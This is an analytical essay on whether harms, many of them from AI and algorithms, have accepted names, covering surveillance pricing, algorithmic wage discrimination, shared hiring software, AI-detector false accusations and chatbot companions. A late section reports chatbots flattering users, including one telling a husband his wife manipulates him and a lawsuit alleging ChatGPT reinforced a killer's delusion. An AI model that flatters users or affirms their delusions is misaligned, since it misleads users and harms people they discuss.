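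The legal and everyday meanings of "sexual harassment" still differ. An employee can correctly say that her manager harassed her and still have no legal claim, because a court finds his conduct neither severe nor pervasive. A victim who relies on the everyday meaning may discover the difference only after she has complained. *How Sexual Harassment Law Failed Its Feminist Roots* argues that courts could apply the existing rules in a way that better serves women's equality at work, which was the law's purpose.

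### What a bad name does

A bad name for a harm can make the company behind it seem less responsible. Felstiner and colleagues note that people are more likely to complain if they think someone caused the harm on purpose. "Hallucination" suggests a symptom of illness in the machine, which makes it harder to see a company's decision behind a false accusation of murder, though noyb's complaints show that people still can.

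"Deepfake" has a different fault. It describes the technique, which suits a forged speech better than a pornographic video. Legislators can write "intimate images" and "consent" into a law instead, but a victim explaining her situation to a school or an employer usually has only the word "deepfake".

The term "filter bubble" became popular without enough evidence to support it, so people who rely on it may choose the wrong remedy. Someone who blames an algorithm for her one-sided feed may switch off personalisation and still see much the same opinions.

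All three names still did some good, because they made a problem easy to mention.

### Measuring the effect of a name

Felstiner and colleagues warned that naming is "hard to study empirically". To find out why some shipyard workers don't realise they have asbestosis, a researcher must first know which workers have it, but asking workers about their symptoms may make them notice the disease.

They suggested two ways round this. Sometimes records show who has suffered an injury, as loan documents do for buyers with unfair contracts. In other cases, knowing the overall rate of injury is enough. Suppose 30% of people exposed to a certain level of radiation will develop cancer, but only 10% know they are ill. If schooling helps people recognise the disease and has no effect on who gets it, the 10% should have had more years of school on average than everyone else.

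Both methods could work for some online harms. A company's records show which customers went through a misleading sign-up page, paid for months and never used the service. A researcher could compare those who complained with those who did not, and check whether complaints rose after the press began using the term "dark pattern".

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups. The first would learn the term "dark pattern" with a few examples, the second would see the same examples without the term, and the third would get neither. Everyone would then use a checkout that adds an item they didn't choose, and the researchers would count how many people noticed and how many complained. The second group is needed because explaining a name also involves explaining the harm. Researchers can't separate the effects of the name and the explanation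 in the publicity of 1977, because it gave women the phrase "sexual harassment" and other women's stories at the same time.

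## How to tell that a harm has no accepted name

A harm can seem nameless for several reasons, and a new word would fix only some of them.

| Situation | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The people affected have no concept for the harm | Wendy Sanford, who took her depression for a personal failing | Comparing experiences |
| They have a concept but no word | The women in the Cornell office before someone suggested "harassment" | A name |
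| Specialists have a term that the public does not know | "Sycophancy" before April 2025 | Publicity or a plainer word |
| The public has a word with no legal standing | "Sexual harassment" in early 1976 | A statute or a court ruling |
| A misleading name crowds out a better one | "Deepfake", for sexual images made without consent | Persuading people to use the better name |

A harm still lacks an accepted name if only specialists have a term for it, because the people who suffer it can't use a word they have never heard. If the word is familiar but no law covers the harm, it already has a name, though it still needs a remedy.

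### When the wrong concept is in the way

Most accounts of hermeneutical injustice, including Miranda Fricker's, assume that something is missing from the shared vocabulary. Falbo argues that the injustice can also come from concepts people already have. Her main example is the case of Chanel Miller. Brock Turner, a student and swimmer at Stanford University, sexually assaulted Miller while she was unconscious. Miller knew what had happened to her, and everyone in the case knew the word "rapist". But Turner's father wrote to the judge mostly about his son's studies and sport, and a friend wrote that Turner was not a monster. In Falbo's analysis, people who saw Turner as a "golden boy" and thought of rapists as monsters or strangers could not believe he was a rapist. The judge sentenced him to six months in jail, and he served three.

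Someone can have a concept and still fail to apply it correctly. Falbo gives the example of a person who knows what a fruit is but doesn't realise that an avocado is one. She calls Wood's kind of injustice "negative", because a concept was absent, and Miller's "positive", because distorting concepts were present. A new word does not fix the positive kind, because people have to stop relying on the distorting concept, which Falbo thinks usually takes a social movement.

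"Deepfake" and "hallucination" fit her account only loosely. The distorting concepts she describes make unjust treatment seem normal, whereas "deepfake" draws attention to the forgery instead of the abuse. A closer match is in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which described AI cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, so the drivers lost bonuses. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, by the law professor Veena Dubal (2023), identifies the company as Amazon, which does not employ these drivers directly. It hires small delivery firms and pays them partly through bonuses based on scores, and it constantly changes how it calculates those scores.

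The Blueprint treated the harm as a mistake by the cameras. Dubal asks whether the real harm was the payment system. The cameras did make mistakes, but calling the harm a mistake implies that better cameras would solve the problem. Even with perfect cameras, the delivery firms could not predict what Amazon would pay them.

### Four tests

A harm is a good candidate for a new name if it passes these tests:

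1. It recurs. People who don't know each other report it, preferably from different products.
2. They need a long description to report it. One way to check is to give a stranger a one-line version and see whether she understands what was wrong.
3. Existing terms miss what is wrong with it. The comparison should be with the best existing term, including legal and specialist ones.
4. A new term would change what someone could do, such as find other victims, make a complaint or draft a bill.

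The third and fourth tests help avoid inventing a name for a harm that already counts as fraud, negligence or discrimination. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to get a pensioner's money has committed fraud. A lender whose software marks women down is discriminating, as St George's medical school was in the 1980s. A new name for either could lead the victim to think she has to wait for a new law when she could use an existing one.

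Extra names also make harms harder to count. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues complain in *The AI risk repository* (2026) that people who discuss AI risks already use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

But the third test can be too strict. The women in Ithaca needed a new term in 1975 because "discrimination" did not describe what the professor had done. Someone applying the test then might have told them they didn't need one, because sex discrimination was already illegal. Courts did later treat sexual harassment at work as sex discrimination. The test should count an existing term only if people would think of using it.

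### Where to look

Researchers have published many lists of harms from AI. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a well-known one for language models, and in 2023, Renee Shelby and colleagues published one for algorithmic systems in general. These lists are a quick way to find out whether a harm already has a specialist term.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues, is a database of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the latest version, Version 4, added nine frameworks with about 200 risk categories, taken from government and industry reports, journal articles, conference papers and preprints. The 1,725 risks presumably include many near-duplicates, since the researchers themselves complain about inconsistent terms.

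Combining lists fills some of the gaps in each. According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), even the most thorough framework in the repository's first version missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks combined. That figure counts only risks that at least one framework included, so it leaves out any harms they all missed.

A taxonomy built this way can include a harm only after someone has described it in a report or paper. Most people who write those are academics, officials or company staff, and few of them depend on an app that changes their pay from one job to the next. They might well list "unfair pay" as a risk, but they are less likely to know what it is like to be unable to work out your own wage.

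Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, depend less on experts' foresight because they record things that have happened. They work best for events with a date and an identifiable victim, such as a false arrest. If a shop overcharges a customer by a few cents on each of a thousand purchases, there may never be an incident to report.

Complaints to regulators come only from affected people who noticed something and blamed a company for it. A shopper, for example, normally sees one price and has nothing to compare it with. Wilkins reports in *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* that the New York City Council called the practice of basing prices on personal data "invisible to consumers". Complaint forms also tend to offer fixed categories, so an unnamed harm may end up under "billing" or "other". Long complaints filed under "other"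 would be a good place to start looking.

Interviews are better for finding out how people describe something before they have a word for it. Dubal spent several years studying ride-hail drivers in California, and those who depended most on the work often compared it to gambling, which no regulator's form would have listed as a category. But she studied workers who were organising, who may have had more grievances than other drivers and more practice in expressing them. Interviews also can't establish how the software sets pay, since the drivers don't know. Uber has called the suggestion that it varies pay according to profiles of its users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect", and Dubal writes that there is no way to judge whether this is true.

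### Testing "algorithmic wage discrimination"

In a draft of her article posted on 23 January 2023, Dubal defined algorithmic wage discrimination as paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data such as their location and behaviour. The definition includes the software's decisions about who gets which job, because a driver earns nothing while waiting for a passenger.

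The practice seems to recur. Dubal found signs of it beyond Uber and Amazon, in software that assigns tasks to hospital porters and nurses and assesses their performance. It also took some explaining. The public radio station WFDD (2023) reported on two brothers who drove for Uber and opened the app in the same room. The app showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one of them slightly more money. Without Dubal's term, they would have had to describe the whole experiment to explain their complaint.

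Existing terms miss part of what is wrong. Illegal discrimination normally involves a protected characteristic such as race or sex, which the software might not use. A company can obey minimum-wage law and still vary pay unpredictably above the minimum. *Gig Companies Are Manipulating Their Workers. Dark Patterns Laws Should Step In*, an article in a New York University law journal, proposes extending laws on dark patterns to the workplace. This would help with an app that tricks drivers into working longer, but an offer can be clear and still be lower than a colleague's.

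Other scholars had described the practice as a kind of pricing. Dubal chose "wage" because Americans tend to see price controls as interference in the free market but accept minimum wages. Her term passes the fourth test fairly well because it suggests a remedy that people already consider legitimate. Drivers adopted the term after she posted the draft, and recorded more cases in which the app offered drivers sitting side by side different base pay for the same ride.

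These recordings show that pay differs, but not that personal data caused the difference. Uber could be varying offers at random, much as Google's results varied between identical new accounts.

### "Surveillance" or "personalized" pricing

Companies can charge each customer as much as they think she will pay. In July 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to study the companies that sell services for doing this, and called the practice "surveillance pricing". It is unclear who first used the phrase. Scientific American called it "more Orwellian" than "algorithmic personalized pricing", the term some experts used.

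"Surveillance pricing" passes the third test because it identifies the use of personal data as the objectionable part. Some people think it is a new name for something old. American Action Forum's *What the FTC Should Want to Know About “Surveillance Pricing”* describes the practice as a form of price discrimination, the economists' term for charging customers different prices for the same thing, and quotes Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, who called it "ancient and commonplace for many products and services". A market trader does size up each customer, but the customer knows she is haggling, and the trader has not seen her browsing history. The older term also covers student discounts, which hardly anyone resents.

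"Surveillance pricing" may not remain the accepted name. On 19 August 2026 the FTC, under new leadership, proposed a policy on "personalized pricing". The Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) explains that the two terms usually mean the same thing, and that many companies also prefer "personalized pricing". That term makes the practice sound like a service to the customer. If it displaces "surveillance pricing", it could be rather like one of Falbo's distorting concepts, because a shopper would find it harder to explain her objection.

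According to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026), the FTC says it will act against deceptive or unfair uses of personalized pricing, even though it uses the milder name. It concedes that Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances.

People also apply "surveillance pricing" to cases that may not fit. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and two campaign groups found that shoppers on the delivery app Instacart saw different prices for nearly three-quarters of the products they checked, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random without using personal data, and it stopped the tests that month. The Blaze's *Seattle votes to ban grocery 'surveillance pricing'* (2026) points out that the investigators found no meaningful link between the prices and the shopper characteristics they examined. The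 New York City Council still cited the 23% figure in support of its ban on surveillance pricing, although a ban on using personal data would not stop a company from varying prices at random.

### Bans on prices but not on pay

Legislators acted quickly on prices. These were the main bans of 2026:

| Place | Date | Stage reached | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 28 April | Signed | Groceries |
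| Connecticut | 4 June | Signed | Consumer goods |
| New Jersey | 23 July | Signed | Groceries and related products |
| Seattle | 22 September | Passed by the council, 7–2 | Groceries |
| New York City | 12 November | Passed by the council, 44–5 | Goods and services generally |

New Jersey's act defines "surveillance pricing", according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* (2026). The phrase took about two years to get from the FTC's study into a state law, much less time than "dark pattern" took. Even so, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Maryland had banned "dynamic pricing", which normally means changing prices quickly as market conditions change, with or without personal data.

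New York City's law would also make the practice easier to detect. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), customers could ask a business which personal data it considered when setting a price, and how. The mayor had said he would sign it, and it would take effect a year later. A similar state bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's signature on 24 November.

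No state appears to have banned the equivalent practice for pay, although Dubal named it eighteen months before the FTC began its study of prices. Colorado came closest. Its legislature passed a bill against using surveillance data to set individual prices or wages, but Governor Polis vetoed it on 2 June. In his veto letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), he objected that it "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices". EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replies that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. Polis also complained that the bill covered any technology that "incidentally influences a price or wage amount", instead of defining the misconduct it targeted. That objection also applies to pay, but a narrower bill could meet it.

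Bills on pay elsewhere use terms borrowed from pricing. One in New York would prohibit "surveillance wages", according to BillTrack50's *NY S09132* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4987* (2026) combines both names in its proposed "Surveillance-Based Wage Discrimination Act". The House sent the bill back to committee in March.

The difference probably has more to do with who is affected than with the names. Almost every voter buys groceries, while app-based drivers in the United States are mostly immigrants and members of racial minorities. The industry they work in has also succeeded in politics. Dubal describes how California and Washington State had already passed laws that specifically allowed this kind of pay for certain companies, and how the industry had initiated California's.

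California has since regulated other automated decisions about workers. From July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, according to National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* (2026). The law exempts gig workers, presumably including the drivers Dubal studied.

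## Harms to individuals that may still lack a name

Six harms to individuals are candidates for a name. None clearly passes all four tests, and one of the best-documented harms has the least need for a name.

### Sorted into a group one cannot see

Profiling software can group someone with thousands of strangers in a category she has never heard of. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that this can hide an injustice from the people who suffer it. They attribute this to "epistemic fragmentation", in which people have little or no access to what others see and experience. For example, people at a seminar all hear the same talk and know who else is in the room, but someone watching a video that YouTube recommended doesn't know who else received it.

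In one case, researchers reported in 2015 that Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to users who had set their gender to female. A woman who sees only low-paid jobs can't tell whether everyone sees the same ones, and she probably won't wonder. In the other case, a US health-care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because it used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of their health. The patients did not know that an algorithm was assessing them. In both cases, scientists found the problem by analysing data.

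Like the applicants St George's turned away, someone in this position may know the word "discrimination" without realising it applies to her. Milano and Prunkl add that if an employer tells her she lacked some qualification, she may accept the explanation even if it is misleading.

Both cases are plainly discrimination once someone has the figures, so they don't show that a word is missing. Categories created by software are a better reason for a new name. Facebook's news feed, for example, groups users by similarities that often match no ordinary social category. Suppose an insurer's software charges people more if they fill in forms at night on old phones. Those people have no reason to think of themselves as a group, and discrimination law does not protect them.

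"Epistemic fragmentation" describes why such people never find each other, but not what the insurer did to them. A better name wouldn't help much either until somebody showed them that the others existed. The two brothers could compare their Uber offers because they were sitting in the same room. Most people would need access to the company's data, or a researcher who had it. Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that fragmentation also has benefits, since anonymity lets people explore ideas without fear of the consequences.

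### Rejected by every employer that uses the same system

Kyle Behm was turned down for job after job. He eventually learned that the employers all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have picked up on his mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) retell his story from a book by Cathy O'Neil in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, though they doubt that shared algorithms are as harmful as critics think.

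The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records come from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the rest. It reused a person's results for 330 days, so a second employer often judged an applicant on the same games.

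Among people who applied to ten positions, the software turned down 4% for all ten. To find out whether that was more than chance, the researchers worked out how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. If position *j* recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the probability of failing at all *k* positions is

$$P_0 = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - s_j)$$

On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If ten positions each rejected applicants independently at that rate, about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten. The actual figure was one in 25. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but when the researchers used each position's own rejection rate, they still found more applicants rejected for every position than chance would produce.

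They did not find this pattern in an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies did not all rely on one supplier, and their rejections were close to independent.

"Rejected everywhere" is an exaggeration, though. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and even the least successful person passed 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job. They estimated that someone who applied more widely, but still to related positions, would need 25 applications to reduce her risk of failing at all of them to 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

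Language models could make the problem worse even if employers buy them from different companies. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from different developers choose between pairs of invented candidates. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. Post-training raised the rate of systemic exclusion, meaning consistent rejection across the models, from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of that agreement is good for employers, because the models also became better at judging skills and experience, but they became less likely to choose older applicants too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared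 with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random.

Hedden and Raghavan object that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who don't get one. Suppose two firms hire one person each from three candidates. If both use the same ranking, the first choice takes one job and the second choice gets the other, so only the candidate ranked last is left without work. Any given candidate comes last in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the same candidate ends up jobless in 12 of them, so the probability is one in three either way.

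This is a good answer to the fear that shared software will raise unemployment, but it does less to address Behm's complaint that the same software turned him down each time. If the firms had used different systems, a mistake about him at one would not have carried over to the next.

The best-known lawsuit over shared hiring software is about discrimination, since US law offers no obvious claim for repeated rejection itself. Derek Mobley's 2023 suit against the software company Workday alleges discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. He says companies using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds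 out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology considers only qualifications.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025)), and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to disband that group and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions of people. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, says she will hold a hearing on the class action in March. According to experts it cites, there have been so few such lawsuits because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

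Much of the dispute is about whether the employers used the same system. The plaintiffs say Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday replies that two companies built the three tools in question and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). If Workday is right, Mobley's rejections may have had many separate causes.

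Specialists have several names for this harm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) called it "outcome homogenization", but that also covers a candidate whom every company interviews. "Algorithmic monoculture" describes the cause. Bommasani and colleagues use "systemic rejection", which is accurate but could apply to any kind of discrimination. "Algorithmic blackballing", which Hedden and Raghavan credit to the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, is probably the easiest for a job seeker to understand, but blackballing is deliberate, and here no one may have decided to exclude anybody.

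If one of these names caught on, applicants would have a reason to ask whose software had screened them, and legislators could require employers to answer.

### Unable to make sense of an automated decision

In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) describe what they call "hermeneutic harm", the pain of being unable for a long time to make sense of something that has happened. In their invented example, an AI system rejects a bank loan application from a small business owner with healthy accounts. The bank sends her a huge data file that she can't open, then invites her to a meeting at which its technicians can't tell her which parts of her application counted against her.

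The idea of hermeneutic harm draws on psychological research about how people cope with unexpected events. When an event conflicts with what a person expected of the world, she can reinterpret the event or change her expectations. A business owner denied a loan by an AI system might decide that her finances were weaker than she thought, or that banks are less reasonable. Hermeneutic harm occurs when she can't do either and the conflict continues to distress her. This harm is in addition to losing the loan, and it can occur even if the AI system is neither biased nor faulty.

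Better explanations would help in some cases but not all. In a second version of the story, a bank manager explains the refusal honestly, answers the owner's objections and suggests other ways to borrow. The owner may leave satisfied without the loan, partly because the manager treated her with respect. In another example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because it calculates that stopping would cause a pile-up. The pedestrian may fully understand the reason and still be unable to accept that a machine made that calculation about her.

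"Hermeneutic harm" differs from Fricker's "hermeneutical injustice", in which people lack the concepts to understand their experience. The business owner can't get an explanation that makes sense to her, even though she may have all the concepts she needs and an expert may be able to explain the decision.

Rebera and colleagues acknowledge that the harm is neither new nor specific to AI. Their real-life examples include relatives of murder victims who could not get information from the justice system. For AI, they offer plausible scenarios but no count of people who have suffered this way. People already call baffling official decisions "Kafkaesque", although the word describes the procedure rather than the distress. The harm of not being able to understand something also ought to have a plainer name than "hermeneutic harm".

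A name might still improve the laws that require explanations. Colorado's new act will entitle people to be told what part an automated system played in a decision against them, but a company could comply with a letter that leaves them as confused as before. If legislators saw that confusion as a harm, they might require companies to provide someone who can answer questions.

### Honest work taken for a machine's

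Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York State, received a zero for an essay on Christian and Islamic civilisations because the detection software Turnitin rated it "100 per cent" AI-generated. *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary*, by Tan and Cheong, reports that two other detectors rated it entirely human. Newby said he had spent hours on the essay. According to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, which relays an interview in The Times, he kept asking to see the evidence and the university refused. His family spent more than $100,000 on a lawsuit, and in January 2026 a court annulled the finding.

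How common such errors are depends on the detector. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who gave seven detectors 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors called 61.3% of them AI-generated. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now contributed to the essays.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available AI-text detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. The share of texts flagged ranged from almost none to all, depending on the detector. After a human editor corrected the texts, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The texts came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and the study did not test the leading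 commercial detectors, Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram.

Some commercial detectors seem to do much better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, and they found no sign that it treated international applicants worse. Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about four, compared with about 61,000 at the rate Liang and colleagues found.

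Even a good detector cannot protect honest writers from suspicious readers. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, half of them probably written by AI. The detector GPTZero did not flag about a third of the essays that the officers thought more likely to be AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for quality and for whether AI had actually written them. An honest applicant with a smooth, conventional style may therefore lose a place without ever being accused.

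False accusations of using AI clearly recur, but "they said I used AI and I didn't" is easy to understand, and "false accusation" and "false positive" are already familiar terms. Existing law can also deal with some cases. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed a University of Michigan student to pursue disability discrimination claims, as Dorsey (2026) reports in *U. Mich. Student's AI Bias Claims Survive In Part*. The student says the university mistook writing habits connected with her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders for signs of AI. Accused students mostly need a fair hearing. There is a stronger case for naming the harm to applicants who never learn they were suspected, but they wouldn't know that the name applied to them.

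### Losing a chatbot companion

In February 2023 the company behind the companion chatbot app Replika removed erotic role play. Users complained that their companions had turned cold overnight, and some called the change a "lobotomy". Users also had a milder phrase, "post-update blues", for the period after an update when a companion did not seem like itself.

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how users reacted to the update. Users tended to feel that a different companion had replaced the original. This feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. In further studies, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

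OpenAI provoked a similar reaction in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers, but it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Huiqian Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) analyzed posts from the first protest and found that some people had built their work around the model and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai concluded that taking away users' choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about rights.

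So the harm recurs across products, and the people who suffer it have found each other easily. Psychologists also have terms that fit fairly well. "Ambiguous loss" covers losses without a clear ending, such as when a relative with dementia is present but no longer seems the same person. Losing a companion that keeps its old name after an update is somewhat similar. "Disenfranchised grief" is grief that other people don't recognise as legitimate. Unlike "lobotomy", neither term conveys that a company caused the loss by changing a product.

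The main obstacle for these users may be ridicule. A stranger understands "the company changed my chatbot and I'm grieving" but may not take it seriously, and a new word won't do much to change that. A company may also have a good reason for the change. OpenAI had to rein in GPT-4o's flattery, so some users may have missed behaviour that was bad for them. A name could still help users make modest demands, such as advance notice and a copy of old conversations, which don't require anyone to believe that the chatbot was a person.

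### Harmed by someone else's chatbot

A husband describes a quarrel to a chatbot, which tells him his wife is manipulating him. She never sees the conversation and can't correct it, but it affects her marriage. In September 2025 the news site Futurism reported on people who said a partner's use of ChatGPT had helped end their marriage or relationship.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him.

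Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels support the milder version, but the researchers did not follow the other people in those quarrels. Nobody seems to know how often those people end up worse off than if the user had consulted a loyal friend, or by how much.

Existing terms leave these people out. "Sycophancy" describes what the chatbot does, and "AI psychosis" describes what happens to the user. Lawyers might call Adams a third party and economists might call the damage an externality, but both terms also cover cases like a noisy factory disturbing its neighbors. The new state laws on flattering chatbots protect children who use the chatbots, but not the people whom users of any age discuss with them.

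A recognised name could therefore help, especially as the user himself is unlikely to complain. A wife who could name the problem might get a company to accept reports from people without an account, though it would have to investigate without showing her her husband's private conversations.

One argument against a name is that friends and relatives have always taken sides, often after hearing only one person's account. Another is that a term covering both a sulky husband and a killing may be too broad to be useful. The most serious argument is that the absent person is sometimes in the wrong. A woman may use a chatbot to recognise that her partner is abusing her, and he could then use the new name to dismiss her account as the chatbot's idea.

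### How the six rank

| Rank | Harm | Does it recur? | Is it hard to describe briefly? | Do existing terms miss it? | Would a name help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejection by employers that share a system | Yes, in real hiring records | Yes | Everyday ones do; specialist ones don't | Yes, in demanding to know whose software it was |
| 2 | Harm from another person's chatbot use | Probably, but mostly from individual reports | Partly | Yes | Yes, though abusers could misuse it |
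| 3 | Loss of a chatbot companion | Yes, with several products | No | Partly | Somewhat, in asking for notice |
| 4 | Membership of an invisible group | Probably, but those affected can't report it | Yes | Only if the group has no legal protection | Not much without data |
| 5 | Inability to make sense of a decision | Plausibly, but the main AI examples are invented | Yes | Partly | A little, in improving explanations |
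| 6 | Honest work taken for a machine's | Yes, in many places | No | No | Not much |

This list ranks harms by how much they need a name, not by how serious they are. False accusations come last, although a student can lose a degree because of one. The order of the second and third is the most debatable. Chatbots turning users against their families ranks above grief for chatbots, but the evidence for grief is better, so someone who cared more about evidence than about missing words would swap them.

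## Harms to groups and institutions that may still lack a name

If a thousand people write essays with the same chatbot, each may write a better essay, but the essays become more alike. This loss of variety may be a harm, though no single writer can show that she suffered it.

Such harms are harder to name than a lost job or a false accusation. Felstiner and colleagues' account of disputes starts with a person who perceives an injury, and Fürst's account of how groups build concepts starts with members who have each had the experience. Neither process can start if nobody experiences the harm. The change is also slow enough that people get used to it, and it appears only in a total that someone has to think of counting, whereas unemployment is a total too but each unemployed person knows she has no job.

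### Concepts that fall out of use

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, proposes the term "generative hermeneutical erasure" for the loss of a culture's concepts that may occur when its people think and write through models trained mostly on another culture's texts. Companies train language models largely on Western material, much of it in English, so the models explain things with the concepts most common in that material. Their neutral tone makes those concepts seem universal. As people elsewhere come to rely on the models for learning and searching, they use their own concepts less and may eventually lose them.

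Mollema's main example is the Akan people of Ghana. In Akan thought, *okra* gives life to the body, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance that a father passes to his children. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, how fatherhood shapes children and two similar questions. None of the answers used an Akan concept. He accepts that a chatbot can define these words on request, and he does not think it should answer in Akan terms by default.

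Mollema calls the example hypothetical, and he does not measure whether any Akan speaker has stopped using a concept. Atari and colleagues, whose work he cites, found that ChatGPT's answers reflect a recognisably Western style of thinking. Given "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", for instance, someone thinking in that style would pair the two foods, while people in many other countries would pair bread with the oven that bakes it. This finding is about the model, not its users. An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did study users and found that AI help pushed their prose towards Western styles, but a change in style does not show that people have stopped using a concept. Better evidence would come from following heavy and light chatbot users in Ghana for some years and recording which concepts they use.

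One objection is that cultures share most of their concepts, so that people everywhere reach for an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that he is concerned with the concepts they do not share, which are rare in the training data for that reason.

The harm has several other academic names, including "epistemicide", "epistemic colonization" and "epistemic conformism". All of them need explaining, and so does his.

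The same models might help people find words for their experience. Kay and colleagues suggested that generative AI could produce new "hermeneutical resources", concepts for making sense of one's life. Mollema mentions the idea only in a footnote and leaves open whether it would work. It seems most likely to work when a term already exists but the person has not heard it. A woman who tells a chatbot that her partner monitors her phone and controls her money could learn the term "coercive control".

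It is harder for a model to help someone describe a harm that nobody has named. A model trained on the newspapers of 1974 could not have given Carmita Wood the phrase "sexual harassment", and it might have described the professor's behavior as flirting. It could have suggested inexact terms such as "exploitation", which Fürst considers useful. But each woman would have used the model separately, and the women at Cornell found their concept by hearing one another.

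### Writing and ideas that grow more alike

A chatbot tends to give similar suggestions to everyone who asks it for similar help. Each writer judges a suggestion by whether it improves her own text, and can't see that thousands of others have accepted nearly the same one. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser gave writers ideas from a language model. The ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Other researchers found the same loss of variety in argumentative essays and brainstorming.

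Opinions may converge as well as style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 people in the United States wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 were randomly chosen to have access to a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took neither side. Heavy users also said that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. But participants with access chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

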